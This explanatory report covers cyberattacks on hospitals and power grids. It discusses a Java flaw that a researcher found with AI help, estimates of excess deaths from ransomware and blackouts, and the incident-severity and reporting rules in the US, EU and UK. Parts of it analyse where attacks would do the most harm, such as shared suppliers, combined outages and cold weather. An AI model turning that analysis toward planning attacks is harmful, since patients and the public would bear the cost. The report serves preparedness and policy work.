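Java is a programming language used in many business and hospital systems. The security company Calif found a flaw in Java, nicknamed Java4Shell, that could let outsiders take control of some servers without a password. Some details leaked before the planned announcement. Oracle released a fix on 17 November 2026, and the US cyber defence agency called for immediate patching, according to The Korea Times' *Governments warn Java flaw leaves computer systems open to hackers* (2026).

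Calif's researcher used AI to find the flaw in about an hour and write the first attack code in about two more, for less than $200 in AI charges, according to the article *Javaに重大な脆弱性、JenkinsやKeycloakも突破口に* on the Japanese technology site @IT. A beginner with $200 would probably not get the same result, because the researcher is an expert who had already built the tools and planned the approach, and the code needs adapting to each product.

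Hospitals had to search for Java in their internal networks, medical devices and internet-facing applications, according to UA.News' *US hospitals update Java over critical vulnerability*. Electronic records from Cerner, a large supplier owned by Oracle, also use Java. Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps* explains that other products often contain their own copy of Java, which may not appear in an organisation's software inventory, and that each Java vendor releases its fix on its own schedule. Even a hospital that acts the same day may therefore have to wait for its suppliers. When a similar flaw appeared earlier in another widely used component, AHA (2022) complained that hospital security teams often cannot see such embedded technology.

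Kovacs (2026) reported in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* that attackers were trying to use the Java flaw by 19 November, two days after the fix, but that nobody had confirmed a successful attack. The American Hospital Association knew of no harm to hospitals in the first days. On 30 November, CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026) still reported no mass exploitation. CrowdSec sells protection against such attacks and has little reason to play the threat down, so its report is fairly reassuring. The flaw is hard to exploit because an attack depends on the server's processor and on the application, but the next flaw may be easier to exploit.

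The harm a hospital would suffer from faster attacks depends on how quickly it patches. Suppose attackers need ten days to build a reliable attack, and AI cuts this to two. A hospital that takes 30 days to patch would be exposed for 28 days instead of 20, which is 40% longer. A hospital that takes a week would go from no exposure to five days. AI could therefore remove much of the protection that hospitals now get from patching promptly. It would change less for the slowest hospitals, which attackers can already reach. When WannaCry struck, many NHS computers still lacked the fix that Microsoft had released about two months earlier for the flaw the attack used.

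### One hospital or a shared supplier

When one hospital closes, its patients go elsewhere. Riggi calls the resulting strain on other hospitals the "ransomware blast radius". If a city had five hospitals of equal size, each 90% full, and one closed, the other four would need to run at about 113% of capacity to treat everyone. They might manage this by postponing planned operations. If two closed, the remaining three would need to run at 150%, and some urgent patients would probably have to wait or travel to another city.

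An attack on a shared supplier can affect all five at once. It also avoids much of the coordination problem that GovAI identified for power grids, because the attackers only have to learn one company's systems. If they attacked 100 hospitals separately, with an independent 10% chance of success at each, they would disrupt about ten. The chance of disrupting 30 or more would be less than one in a million. If 30 of those hospitals used the same laboratory company, the attackers would be far more likely to disrupt 30 hospitals by attacking that company, even with only a 1% chance of shutting it down.

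The comparison somewhat exaggerates the danger, because losing a supplier rarely closes a hospital. Still, if losing the laboratory cut the work of thirty hospitals by a fifth, the lost capacity would equal that of six closed hospitals. Over 30 days, that would be 180 hospital-days of lost care, compared with 21 for a single hospital that closed completely for three weeks.

The attacks on Synnovis and Change Healthcare support this reasoning, because both disrupted care at many organisations even though neither company treats patients in hospital beds. In an American Hospital Association survey after the Change Healthcare attack, about three-quarters of hospitals reported a direct effect on patient care.

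Hospitals can also fail together without sharing a supplier, if they run the same vulnerable software. WannaCry spread this way, and an AI system that could adapt one attack to many hospitals might cause similar failures. But the hospitals would differ in their equipment, their patching and how quickly they disconnected, and each could start its own recovery. With a shared supplier, they all have to wait for the same company unless they have an alternative ready. A large supplier can afford better security than a small hospital, which lowers the chance of a successful attack but does little to limit the damage if one succeeds. The damage depends more on whether hospitals can switch to another laboratory or claims processor within days.

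## How many people die when hospitals or power fail

Doctors rarely write "cyberattack" or "power cut" on a death certificate, so most of the evidence is estimates of excess deaths. These are deaths above the number expected for that place and time without the event.

The best hospital study implies about one extra death per ransomware attack among the older American patients it covers. For blackouts, the central estimates range from about 9 to 22 deaths per million person-days without power. Either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

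### Patients in an attacked hospital

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked ransomware attacks on US hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. It focused on patients who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack, because a hospital under attack may turn away some new patients, which changes the mix of people admitted afterwards.

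At the attacked hospitals, the study compares the death rate of patients who were still there on the day of the attack with that of patients who had left in the previous five weeks. It then subtracts the corresponding difference at hospitals that were not under attack at the time, because patients who are still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have already gone home.

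Neprash and colleagues estimated that attacks raised the share of patients who died in hospital by 1.27 percentage points when they compared attacked hospitals with similar hospitals in other parts of the same state. The estimate was 1.40 points when they compared them with hospitals that criminals attacked at least five weeks later. The standard errors imply 95% intervals of about 0.4 to 2.1 points and 0.5 to 2.3 points, respectively.

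The paper's summary gives this as a 34 to 38% increase over an average death rate of about 3.7%, which probably overstates the relative effect on these patients. At the comparison hospitals, patients who were still in hospital on the day had a death rate two to three percentage points higher than other patients, so around 6% of the exposed patients would have died anyway. The increase is a fifth to a quarter of that baseline.

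Two other results are reasons for caution. In an earlier working paper with the same title, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found a smaller, only marginally significant rise of 0.77 points with the first comparison group, and a rise of 1.2 points with the second. The published version matches the comparison hospitals more closely to the attacked ones, which may explain some of the change. Leaving out the two largest attacks lowers the published estimate with the first group slightly, to 1.15 points, but its interval then just includes zero.

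The working paper also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Attacks may have delayed some discharges, so that people who would have died at home or in a hospice soon after discharge died in hospital instead. A real increase may also have been too small to stand out, because many more patients die over the longer period.

However, McGlave and colleagues found a larger rise in the death rate, of 1.28 to 1.87 points, in the 31 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care, as one would expect if the disruption was killing people. It seems more likely than not that ransomware attacks have killed patients, though the number is uncertain.

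*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared English hospital trusts infected in the 2017 attack with the rest and found no difference in deaths in accident and emergency (A&E) departments. The 95% interval ran from 0.1 fewer to 0.1 more deaths per trust per day. But trusts averaged only about 0.3 such deaths a day, so the result does not rule out an increase of a third.

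The study also missed anyone who died on a ward or at home, and Ghafur and colleagues call mortality a crude measure of harm. WannaCry was also milder than many ransomware attacks. Admissions at infected trusts fell by only about 6%, while patient numbers in the American attacks fell by 17 to 25% in the first week, so the two studies' findings are compatible.

By contrast, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that hospitals affected by WannaCry scored about 7 points worse on a standardised mortality index in 2017 (interval 3 to 11). The study included the attack only as a control variable. Hospitals with neglected computers may have had other problems that year, so this is weak evidence that the attack killed anyone.

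Security measures taken after a breach might also do harm. A Vanderbilt University study covered by Krebs on Security (2019) compared death rates at more than 3,000 hospitals, about a tenth of which had suffered a data breach. It found higher death rates among heart patients in the months or years after a breach and attributed them to the security measures taken afterward. Many data breaches, such as those from lost laptops, don't take any systems down, so the result is weak evidence of how dangerous an outage is. But it suggests that counting only the deaths in the first week could miss some.

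### Patients at nearby hospitals

When an attack forces a hospital to divert patients, other hospitals have to take them. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* examined 19,857 visits to emergency departments next to a health system that was under attack for a month. More ambulances arrived, patients waited longer and more of them left without seeing a doctor. The study did not establish how many people died as a result.

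*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports research on hospitals near an attacked one. Among patients there whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. One survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5%, so the result may rest on very few people. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall, but the true effect is probably smaller.

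The evidence points to little or no increase in deaths among all Medicare patients at neighbouring hospitals. For patients already in hospitals in the same region, Neprash and colleagues estimate a rise of 0.13 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.2 to 0.4. The estimate for the single nearest hospital is close to zero, but its interval extends 0.9 points in either direction, so it does not rule out a serious effect at the hospital that takes most of the diverted patients.

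These averages can also hide harm to the few patients for whom minutes matter, such as those with a stroke or cardiac arrest. The harm is worse when the next hospital is far away. In research that Straw and colleagues cite, the journey from an attacked hospital to the nearest unaffected one was four to seven times longer in rural areas than in urban areas.

### Why it is hard to name a victim

In September 2020, ransomware disabled the systems of the university hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany. An ambulance had to take a seriously ill woman to another city, and she died. News reports described her as the first person killed by a cyberattack, and prosecutors investigated possible negligent homicide. They dropped that part of the case after concluding that the delay had probably made no difference because she was so ill.

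*Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes a 2019 attack that locked an Alabama hospital out of its computers for eight days. A mother sued, arguing that staff had missed signs of distress in her baby's heartbeat because the usual monitoring display was down. The baby was born with severe brain damage and died nine months later. The parties settled, so no court decided whether the attack caused the death.

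The Synnovis attack has produced the firmest link so far between a cyberattack and a death. In 2025, a London hospital trust confirmed that a patient's death was linked to a blood test delayed by the attack, though the delay was one of several contributing factors. Straw and colleagues put the total at 170 reported cases of patient harm, including that death.

To identify a person killed by an attack, investigators have to show what would have happened to that patient if the computers had worked. Researchers can estimate extra deaths statistically by working out only what would have happened to the group. Suppose 1,000 patients are in hospital when attacks begin, and about 60 of them would normally die. If the death rate rises by 1.27 percentage points, about 73 die. Researchers can be fairly confident that there were extra deaths without knowing which 13 of the 73 patients would otherwise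 have lived.

Jeff Tully, a doctor who studies attacks on hospitals, told Michigan Public (2023) that there is little data on individual patients, partly because the attacks can damage the systems that record their care. In posts that Straw and colleagues collected, some hospital staff said they had been discouraged from reporting problems. A small number of confirmed deaths is therefore poor evidence that few people have died.

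### How many patients it takes

For hospitals, the calculation is simple:

extra deaths = affected patients × rise in the death rate

If the rise were one in 100, it would take 5,000 affected patients to cause 50 deaths. With Neprash and colleagues' estimates in place of that round number, it would take the following:

| Comparison group | Rise in death rate (95% interval) | Patients needed for 50 extra deaths |
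|---|---|---|
| Similar hospitals in the same state | 1.27 points (0.4–2.1) | 3,900 (2,300–12,300) |
| Hospitals attacked later | 1.40 points (0.5–2.3) | 3,600 (2,200–9,700) |

The 1.27% figure is for older people who were already in hospital, so multiplying it by the number of people whose appointments were cancelled, or by a hospital's annual admissions, would be a mistake. Younger patients die less often. If their normal death rate were 1% and an attack raised it by a fifth, the attack would have to affect 25,000 of them to cause 50 extra deaths.

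Straw and colleagues report that Neprash and colleagues estimated 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, or about one a month. Dividing those totals by the rise in the death rate gives about 5,400 exposed patients. The statistical intervals above are consistent with about 22 to 124 deaths. The working paper counted 74 attacks on 163 hospitals, so the estimate of 69 to 76 deaths is about one per attack, or a little under one for every two hospitals.

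Deaths among patients admitted after the attack add to this. McGlave and colleagues found that the death rate rose by 0.43 to 0.54 percentage points among those admitted in the first week, but they consider this result harder to interpret because hospitals may change which patients they accept. An average attacked hospital admitted about 64 Medicare patients a week. If that fell by a fifth, the extra risk would add roughly a quarter of a death per hospital.

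The two groups together account for about 0.7 deaths per attacked hospital, so it would take attacks on around 70 hospitals to cause 50 deaths. The real number of hospitals is lower, perhaps half that, because the data leave out most people under 65 and older people in privately run Medicare plans. It would be lower still if the outages lasted longer than usual. Based on these estimates, though, an ordinary ransomware attack on one hospital is unlikely to kill dozens of people.

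### New York, Texas and Iberia

Blackouts affect many more people, but each person faces a much smaller risk. The blackout in the north-eastern United States reached New York City on 14 August 2003. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* reports a study that found about 90 excess deaths there, an increase of 28%. Accidental deaths more than doubled, deaths from natural causes rose by a quarter, and people aged 65 to 74 were the most vulnerable.

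The estimated death toll of the February 2021 winter storm in Texas depends heavily on the counting method. The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm. BuzzFeed News compared all deaths in the state that week with the number expected and estimated 702 excess deaths, with a range of 426 to 978. The official count includes only deaths that someone connected with the storm, which is easy to do for hypothermia but difficult for a heart attack in a cold house. The excess estimate includes such heart attacks, but also storm deaths that would have happened even if the power had stayed on, such as those on icy roads.

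The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 lasted about ten hours and came in mild weather, so it is a better test of the effect of losing power alone. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) used records from previous years to estimate how many deaths to expect each day, adjusting for temperature, season and the pandemic. They estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days (95% interval 28 to 300). Officials had confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal.

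Spain's own monitoring system gave a similar but less certain figure. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated 147 excess deaths, with an interval from −35 to 330. Of the 161 other three-day periods it compared from the same time of year, 11 had larger excesses without any blackout, so chance is hard to rule out.

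Neither study found excess deaths on the day itself, and Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess in Spain over the whole week. They suggest that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. That would still be a harm, but a smaller one than the three-day figure implies. In Portugal they found no clear increase. Their estimate there includes 28 fewer deaths than expected among people over 84 on the day of the blackout, the kind of odd result that chance can produce in small groups.

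Hurricane Maria caused a much longer outage when it struck Puerto Rico in September 2017. In one survey, households had gone without electricity for an average of 84 days by the end of the year. The official death toll stood at 64 for months. The government then adopted an estimate of 2,975 excess deaths (interval 2,658 to 3,290) from a separate team at George Washington University.

The rates in the table are each death estimate divided by a rough count of person-days without power. The New York count assumes 8 million people were without power for a day, and the count for Spain assumes 45 million were without it for ten hours. The Texas count is based on a University of Houston survey, which found that 69% of residents on the state's grid lost power, for an average of 42 hours. The ranges reflect only the uncertainty in the death estimates.

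| Blackout | Excess deaths | Person-days without power | Deaths per million person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | About 90 | 8 million | 11 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 2,975 (2,658–3,290) | At least 277 million | 11 at most |
| Texas, 2021 | 702 (426–978) | 31 million | 22 (14–31) |
| Spain, 2025 | 167 (28–300) | 19 million | 9 (1–16) |

These figures are surprisingly close given how different the events were, though some of that is probably luck. Two of the events were natural disasters that also killed people in other ways, so their figures overstate the effect of losing power. Puerto Rico's rate does not suggest that each extra day without power is much deadlier than the first, but people there had time to buy generators, receive aid or leave, which might be impossible if half a country lost power at once.

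At these rates, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, which caused roughly 70,000 person-days without power, would have led to about one death, too few to detect. GovAI's scenario of 700 million person-days would cause around 6,000 deaths at the Spanish rate and 16,000 at the Texan one. These figures are extrapolations from much smaller or very different events, not forecasts, but they suggest that a blackout large enough to cost $100 billion would also kill thousands of people.

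### What kills people in a blackout

Weather probably makes the largest difference to the number of deaths. Of the 246 deaths in the official Texas count, 161 were from exposure to cold. Most modern heating needs electricity, even when it burns gas, because its fans, pumps and thermostats are electric. In a heatwave, people lose air conditioning instead. An attacker who could choose the day would therefore greatly influence how many people die.

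During power cuts, some people die of carbon monoxide poisoning after running a generator in a garage or bringing a barbecue indoors, because the gas has no smell. It caused 19 of the deaths in the official Texas count. In Iberia, carbon monoxide poisoning and fires from candles or improvised heating caused four of the eight reported deaths. The risk grows as people become colder and more desperate, but public warnings can prevent some of these deaths.

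Even a short blackout can kill people who depend on an electric ventilator or oxygen machine at home. A battery may last for hours, after which the patient needs a spare, an oxygen cylinder or a hospital. Blackouts therefore also send these patients to emergency departments when the departments are under strain.

Deaths from delayed care are harder to trace. In New York, researchers suspected that stopped lifts and underground trains had forced frail people to climb stairs and walk, while ambulances took longer to respond and pharmacies closed. In Spain, Konstantinoudis and Riou estimated that the excess deaths were concentrated among women aged 85 and over, which they think fits disruption to home nursing and care homes. But the monitoring study found the clearest rise among people aged 65 to 84, so that explanation remains a guess.

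These risks vary, and some blackouts barely raise the number of recorded deaths. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found little effect on deaths in the Tokyo area, but Konstantinoudis and Riou cite a rise in deaths of about 11% in the three days after a typhoon blackout there in 2019.

### How long hospital generators last

In the United States, hospital generators for life-support systems have to take over within ten seconds of a power cut, and batteries supply power until then. The generators often supply only part of the building. Operating theatres, intensive care and emergency lighting have priority, while air conditioning, some lifts and some scanners may stay off.

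Fuel is the first limit on how long the generators can run. A one-megawatt diesel generator burns roughly 270 litres an hour at full load, so a 20,000-litre tank would last about three days. Staff can make the fuel last longer by switching off whatever they can spare. Many American hospitals plan around 96 hours because their main accrediting body asks them to work out how they would manage for that long without outside help. It does not require them to keep 96 hours of fuel, and some rely on deliveries.

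Fuel deliveries are the weak point in a wide blackout, because diesel runs short as demand for it rises. Lorries may also struggle to get through, and a priority contract helps only if the supplier can still operate.

Generators also break down. Researchers at NREL estimated in 2020 that a well-maintained diesel generator had about an 80% chance of running for two weeks without failing. A hospital with two such generators, each able to carry the critical load, would have about a 96% chance of keeping at least one running that long if they failed independently. But failures are often linked, because the machines may share a fuel supply, a control panel or a basement that floods. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, water disabled the fuel pumps at Bellevue Hospital in New York. Staff and soldiers hand-carried diesel to generators on the 13th floor, but the hospital still had to evacuate.

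A hospital with working generators and ample fuel should get through an outage like the Iberian one without losing critical power. Getting through a week-long outage is much less certain, especially for a small hospital with one generator.

### Losing power and hospitals together

The estimates so far treat hospital attacks and blackouts separately. If both happened at once, adding the two death tolls would probably underestimate the total, because hospitals save some of the people a blackout would otherwise kill.

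Some of the extra harm from a combined attack arises because more patients would face a higher death rate. Suppose a region's hospitals would normally treat 10,000 emergency patients and 200 of them, or 2%, would die. A blackout that brought in 30% more patients would cause 60 extra deaths at the same death rate. An attack on the hospitals that raised the death rate to 2.6% would also cause 60 extra deaths if the number of patients stayed the same. Together, the two would cause 138 extra deaths, 15% more than the 120 they would cause separately.

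The larger danger is that each failure could remove the backup for the other. A hospital that loses its records can usually send patients to neighbouring hospitals, but during a blackout those may be full and running on generators. Staff without computers rely on telephones, and the phone network may fail once its batteries run down. A patient whose oxygen machine stops at home needs an emergency department that can take them. If these problems raised the death rate in the example to 4%, there would be 320 extra deaths instead of 138.

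The total could also be less than the sum in some cases. The same frail patient might have died from either failure alone, and a hospital failure would not disrupt operations that managers had already cancelled because of a blackout. These overlaps seem likely to matter less than the loss of backups in a long outage, but nobody has measured either effect.

The closest real events are hurricanes. In New Orleans in 2005, Memorial Medical Center lost its last generators about two days after Hurricane Katrina struck, and the building became dangerously hot. Rescuers later recovered 45 bodies there. Some of those patients had been close to death before the storm, so it is impossible to say how many died because the power failed. In the household survey from Puerto Rico, about a third of deaths after Hurricane Maria were attributed to delayed or interrupted medical care. This suggests that failing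 health services add a lot to the death toll of a long blackout, although roads and water supplies had failed as well.

A new study led by Neprash may provide better evidence on hospitals. It examines ransomware attacks on rural hospitals and on hospitals that treat many poor patients, according to McDill (2026), in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*. These hospitals have less money for recovery, and the rural ones have fewer hospitals nearby, so the average for all US hospitals may understate their risk. The study won't show what happens when the power also fails.

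The first death counts after a combined failure would probably be too low. During the Iberian blackout, Spain's mortality monitoring system stopped receiving death notifications for several days. García-García and colleagues found that the final figures were unaffected because the missing reports arrived later. In a combined failure, hospitals that had lost their records might never be able to send those reports.

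## Rules that separate a contained incident from a serious one

Good estimates of excess deaths arrive months or years after an incident. Authorities have to judge how serious it is within hours, so they use what they can learn quickly, such as whether an intruder reached a control system or how many customers lost power. Their rules include severity scales, which help them decide how much of the government responds, and reporting thresholds, which determine whether a utility or hospital has to report the incident. The two often give different results for the same incident.

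### The US scale, from white to black

The US government has rated cyber incidents on a six-level scale since 2016. The tests in the table come from CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*.

| Level | Colour | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | The event is unconfirmed or inconsequential |
| 1, low | Green | It is unlikely to affect public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence |
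| 2, medium | Yellow | It may affect one of these |
| 3, high | Orange | It is likely to have a demonstrable effect on one of these |
| 4, severe | Red | It is likely to have a significant effect on one of these, apart from public confidence |
| 5, emergency | Black | It poses an imminent threat to wide-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives |

An intrusion can reach Level 5 before anyone loses power, because the test is an imminent threat. The test sets no minimum for lives threatened, deaths or damage, so read literally it could cover an attack that endangers a few patients in one hospital. Officials probably have something much larger in mind. The plan matches Level 5 to the top level of the national disaster scale, which is for events that need more help than any level of government can provide, so Level 5 overlaps with a catastrophic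 incident.

Level 3 is the most important step for the government's response, because an incident at that level counts as "significant" and federal agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to set shared priorities. The National Security Council or its cyber response group can order the agencies to form one, and two or more agencies can also request it. The plan also calls for a coordination group when a significant incident affects infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country.

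In November 2026, Newsweek reported on American plans for responding to a "black" attack. A Greek newspaper's account of that report, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), shows that the plan is not new. The draft, CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), dates from December 2024, and public comments closed on 14 February 2025. It says it does not represent the government's final position, and no final version is publicly known.

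The draft keeps the six levels and applies to incidents at Level 2 or above. Under it, the agencies in the cyber response group decide by consensus how severe an incident is, and the National Security Council decides if they disagree. The draft also explains that the Secretary of Homeland Security can declare a significant incident and open a special fund, but only if other resources are likely to be insufficient. The declaration lapses after 120 days unless the Secretary renews it.

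The plan covers only the cyber side of an incident. If an attack caused a blackout, the plan would guide responders in removing the intruders, while other emergency plans would deal with people without heating and hospitals that needed diesel. The plan is also voluntary for private companies, which own most of the infrastructure. CSIS adds that CISA, which coordinates the response, lacks clear authority to direct other agencies in a crisis.

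CISA also scores each incident. Its *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* list eight factors, including how badly the incident disrupts services, how hard recovery will be, who the attacker seems to be and how much harm could follow. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national cyber policies, CISA takes a weighted average of the answers to get a score from 0 to 100, which corresponds to a colour. Averaging can understate an incident that is alarming on only one factor. For example, if current disruption and potential harm each counted for half, an intruder who had disrupted nothing but could black out a city might score 0 on the first and 90 on the second, for an average of 45. The real formula has more factors and different weights, but it would dilute a high score in the same way.

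The draft describes the levels as a qualitative starting point for discussion, so two careful officials could reasonably rate the same incident one level apart. Such a disagreement matters most around Level 3. *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland* examined three incidents and found that two missed the "significant" threshold even though they affected the whole country, which badly hampered coordination.

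### When a power company has to report

Electricity rules are more precise and have much shorter deadlines. American power companies face two main ones. CIP-008, a standard from NERC, which oversees the North American grid, covers intrusions into the computers that run the high-voltage system, whether or not anyone loses power. The Energy Department's form DOE-417 covers cyberattacks as well as storms, equipment failures and other problems. The table lists their most relevant triggers, along with the European Union's rule for electricity.

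| Rule | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-008 | An intruder compromises or disrupts a covered control system or the defences around it | 1 hour |
| CIP-008 | An intruder tries to compromise one and fails | End of the next day |
| DOE-417 | A cyber event interrupts the operation of the electrical system | 1 hour |
| DOE-417 | The system loses 300 megawatts or more of demand, uncontrolled, for at least 15 minutes | 1 hour |
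| DOE-417 | Operators shed 100 megawatts or more in an emergency | 1 hour |
| DOE-417 | A cyber event could affect the reliability of supply | 6 hours |
| DOE-417 | More than 50,000 customers lose power for an hour or more | 6 hours |
| EU network code | An attack rates "high" or "critical" on a five-level scale | 4 hours |

For comparison, 300 megawatts is roughly the average electricity use of 250,000 American homes.

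The CIP-008 deadlines apply to control systems NERC rates as having a high or medium impact on the grid. Smaller sites follow a lighter rule, and most local distribution equipment falls outside NERC's standards. This is a large gap, because the 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off local distribution. A similar attack in the United States might not count under CIP-008, depending on the equipment, but it would meet at least two of the DOE-417 triggers.

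The number of reported attacks can depend heavily on the reporting rule. When FERC, the federal energy regulator, ordered a stricter version of CIP-008 in 2018, it pointed out that utilities had reported no incidents under the old version for 2016. DOE-417 reports for the same year included four cyber incidents, two of them only suspected, and a federal response team had handled 59 in the energy sector. Many of the 59 may have been minor or have involved oil and gas companies. Still, the count of zero mostly reflected the old rule, which required a report only if an incident disrupted work the grid relied on. A low number of reported attacks may therefore reflect what companies had to report rather than how safe the grid is.

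A DOE-417 report can also make an incident sound worse than it was. In March 2019, an attacker exploited a known flaw to make firewalls restart at wind and solar sites in the western United States. Control-room staff lost contact with the sites for less than five minutes at a time. The report classified this as a cyber event that interrupted electrical operations, but the sites kept generating and no customer lost power. It was a contained incident by the definitions used here.

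None of the triggers is designed to identify a catastrophe. An outage that just meets the 50,000-customer threshold comes to about 5,000 person-days without power, if each account serves 2.4 people. By the earlier estimate, a blackout that does $10 billion in damage would come to 70 million person-days, about 14,000 times as many. DOE-417 reports include the number of customers and megawatts affected, so officials could tell the two outages apart, but the form has no higher category for the larger one.

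The European rule is a 2024 regulation on cyberattacks that could affect electricity flows between countries. It applies to companies that authorities have classed as having a high or critical impact on those flows. Staff at these companies rate an attack by its severity and by what it could do to the systems it has exposed, so a company may have to report an attack that has not yet interrupted anything. Four hours is a short time to make that judgement. Staff at the smaller Polish heat and power plant attacked in December 2025 at first blamed a contractor, and investigators needed more than three months to reconstruct the attack.

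Nearly all the reporting deadlines depend on the company detecting the incident. The one-hour limit in CIP-008 starts when a company determines that an incident is reportable, and the European limit starts when the company becomes aware of one. Neither limit starts while an intruder remains undetected, even if that lasts a year.

### Lost records and lost care

American hospitals also have a national reporting duty, but it depends on whether patient privacy was breached, not on whether ambulances had to go elsewhere. Under the federal breach notification rule, a hospital must tell the Department of Health and Human Services when someone gains improper access to unprotected patient information. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital has up to 60 days after discovering it to report it. Hospitals can report smaller breaches annually.

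Ransomware usually counts anyway, because under the department's guidance a hospital should presume a breach if attackers have encrypted its records, unless it can show a low probability that they compromised the information. But the number of people reported as affected is a poor measure of how much care was lost. Change Healthcare first reported its 2024 attack five months after it began, with a placeholder figure of 500 people, and the count eventually reached about 193 million. Neither figure measured how many pharmacies could not process prescriptions in the first week.

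Care can also stop without a large loss of data. The University of Vermont's health network lost access to its electronic records for nearly four weeks after a ransomware attack in 2020, and some cancer patients had to go elsewhere for treatment. The network said it found no evidence that the attackers took patient information.

Some rules do count interrupted care. Since October 2024, New York State has required hospitals to report an incident within 72 hours if it materially harms their normal operations, is reasonably likely to do so, or puts ransomware on a material part of their systems. This is closer to what emergency planners need, though hospitals have some room to interpret "material".

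CISA also collects voluntary reports from all kinds of infrastructure. A draft of its questions, CISA's *Prioritized Voluntary Incident Reporting Form Question Set*, contains the most direct scale of harm to the public:

- Low: minor injuries that need no emergency response, or the loss of a service such as electricity for less than a day.
- Moderate: injuries that need an emergency response but are easily treated, a loss of service for one to seven days, or strain on health care.
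- High: serious injuries, a loss of service for more than a week, or hospitals diverting patients or cancelling care.
- Critical: at least one death, or a catastrophic effect on public safety, such as health care ceasing to function.

This scale doesn't account for how many people lose a service, so it would rank some incidents strangely. The attack on the University of New Mexico's hospital would rate "high" because ambulances had to go elsewhere for two hours, a period in which the hospital would normally see about 23 emergency patients. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine cut power to about 250,000 people for around six hours, but it would rate "low" unless someone was hurt. This ranking makes some sense, since losing a trauma centre is more dangerous per person than losing electricity for an afternoon.

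It also puts an incident that causes one death in the same top category as one that causes thousands. The category helps find incidents that killed someone, but it can't identify the much rarer ones that could be called catastrophic. It also depends on hospitals recognising that a death is linked to the attack, which they seldom do.

### The American rule that is not yet in force

The planned federal reporting rule would cover both grids and hospitals. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, or CIRCIA, in 2022, and CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024. Companies would have 72 hours to report a covered incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The rule would apply to about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

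An incident must be "substantial" to be covered. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) describes four ways to meet this test: a substantial loss of data or of access to systems, a serious effect on safety, a significant disruption of operations, or a significant compromise through a third party. A hospital that diverted ambulances would probably have to report the incident even if nobody had touched its patient records. The third-party criterion matters too, because many hospitals share suppliers.

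MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA missed its September 2026 target for the rule and sent the final text for White House review on 1 October. The review was still under way on 11 November. CISA introduced a new version of its voluntary reporting form on 9 November, but that created no new duties. National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. Its definitions could change before the final text appears, since companies have asked for clearer ones and less paperwork.

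For now, the United States requires fast reports of attacks on the high-voltage grid and slower reports of stolen patient records, but reporting interrupted hospital care is mostly voluntary. These rules seem poorly matched to the risk, because attackers have interrupted care at American hospitals many times but have caused no publicly known large blackout in the country.

### The European and British tests

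The EU's general cybersecurity law, NIS2, defines a "significant" incident the same way for electricity companies, hospitals and many other organisations. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption to the organisation's services, serious financial loss for the organisation, or considerable harm to other people. The organisation must then send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and usually a final report a month after that.

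The words "could cause" make NIS2 much broader than a rule that covers only actual outages. An intrusion that gave someone control of breakers would probably meet the test even if they left the breakers alone. The law's weakness is that it sets no numerical thresholds for power companies or hospitals. National authorities can add their own, so a disruption that is reportable in one country may be a borderline case in another. A separate EU regulation does set thresholds for some digital suppliers, including the cloud companies that many hospitals use. One trigger is a death, and another is a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of yearly turnover, whichever is lower.

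Britain's 2018 regulations give an operator 72 hours to report an incident that has already significantly affected the continuity of an essential service. Significance depends on how many users are affected, how long the incident lasts and how large an area it covers. The regulations normally cover a power generator only if it and its affiliates together have at least two gigawatts of capacity, so the small British generator attacked in July 2026 had no duty to report.

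The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, proposed a broader test. It would cover incidents capable of having a significant effect and require a first notice within 24 hours. Regulators could also designate critical suppliers. That might help in cases like the Synnovis attack, which hit a laboratory supplier to hospital trusts, because the 2018 duties fall on the trusts.

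Britain also has two severity scales that create no duty to report. The National Cyber Security Centre's scale has six categories. The highest is for attacks that cause sustained disruption to essential services or harm national security, and that lead to severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. The centre's head said in 2018 that WannaCry belonged in the second-highest category. That seems right, because the attack disrupted hospitals across England but most recovered within a week.

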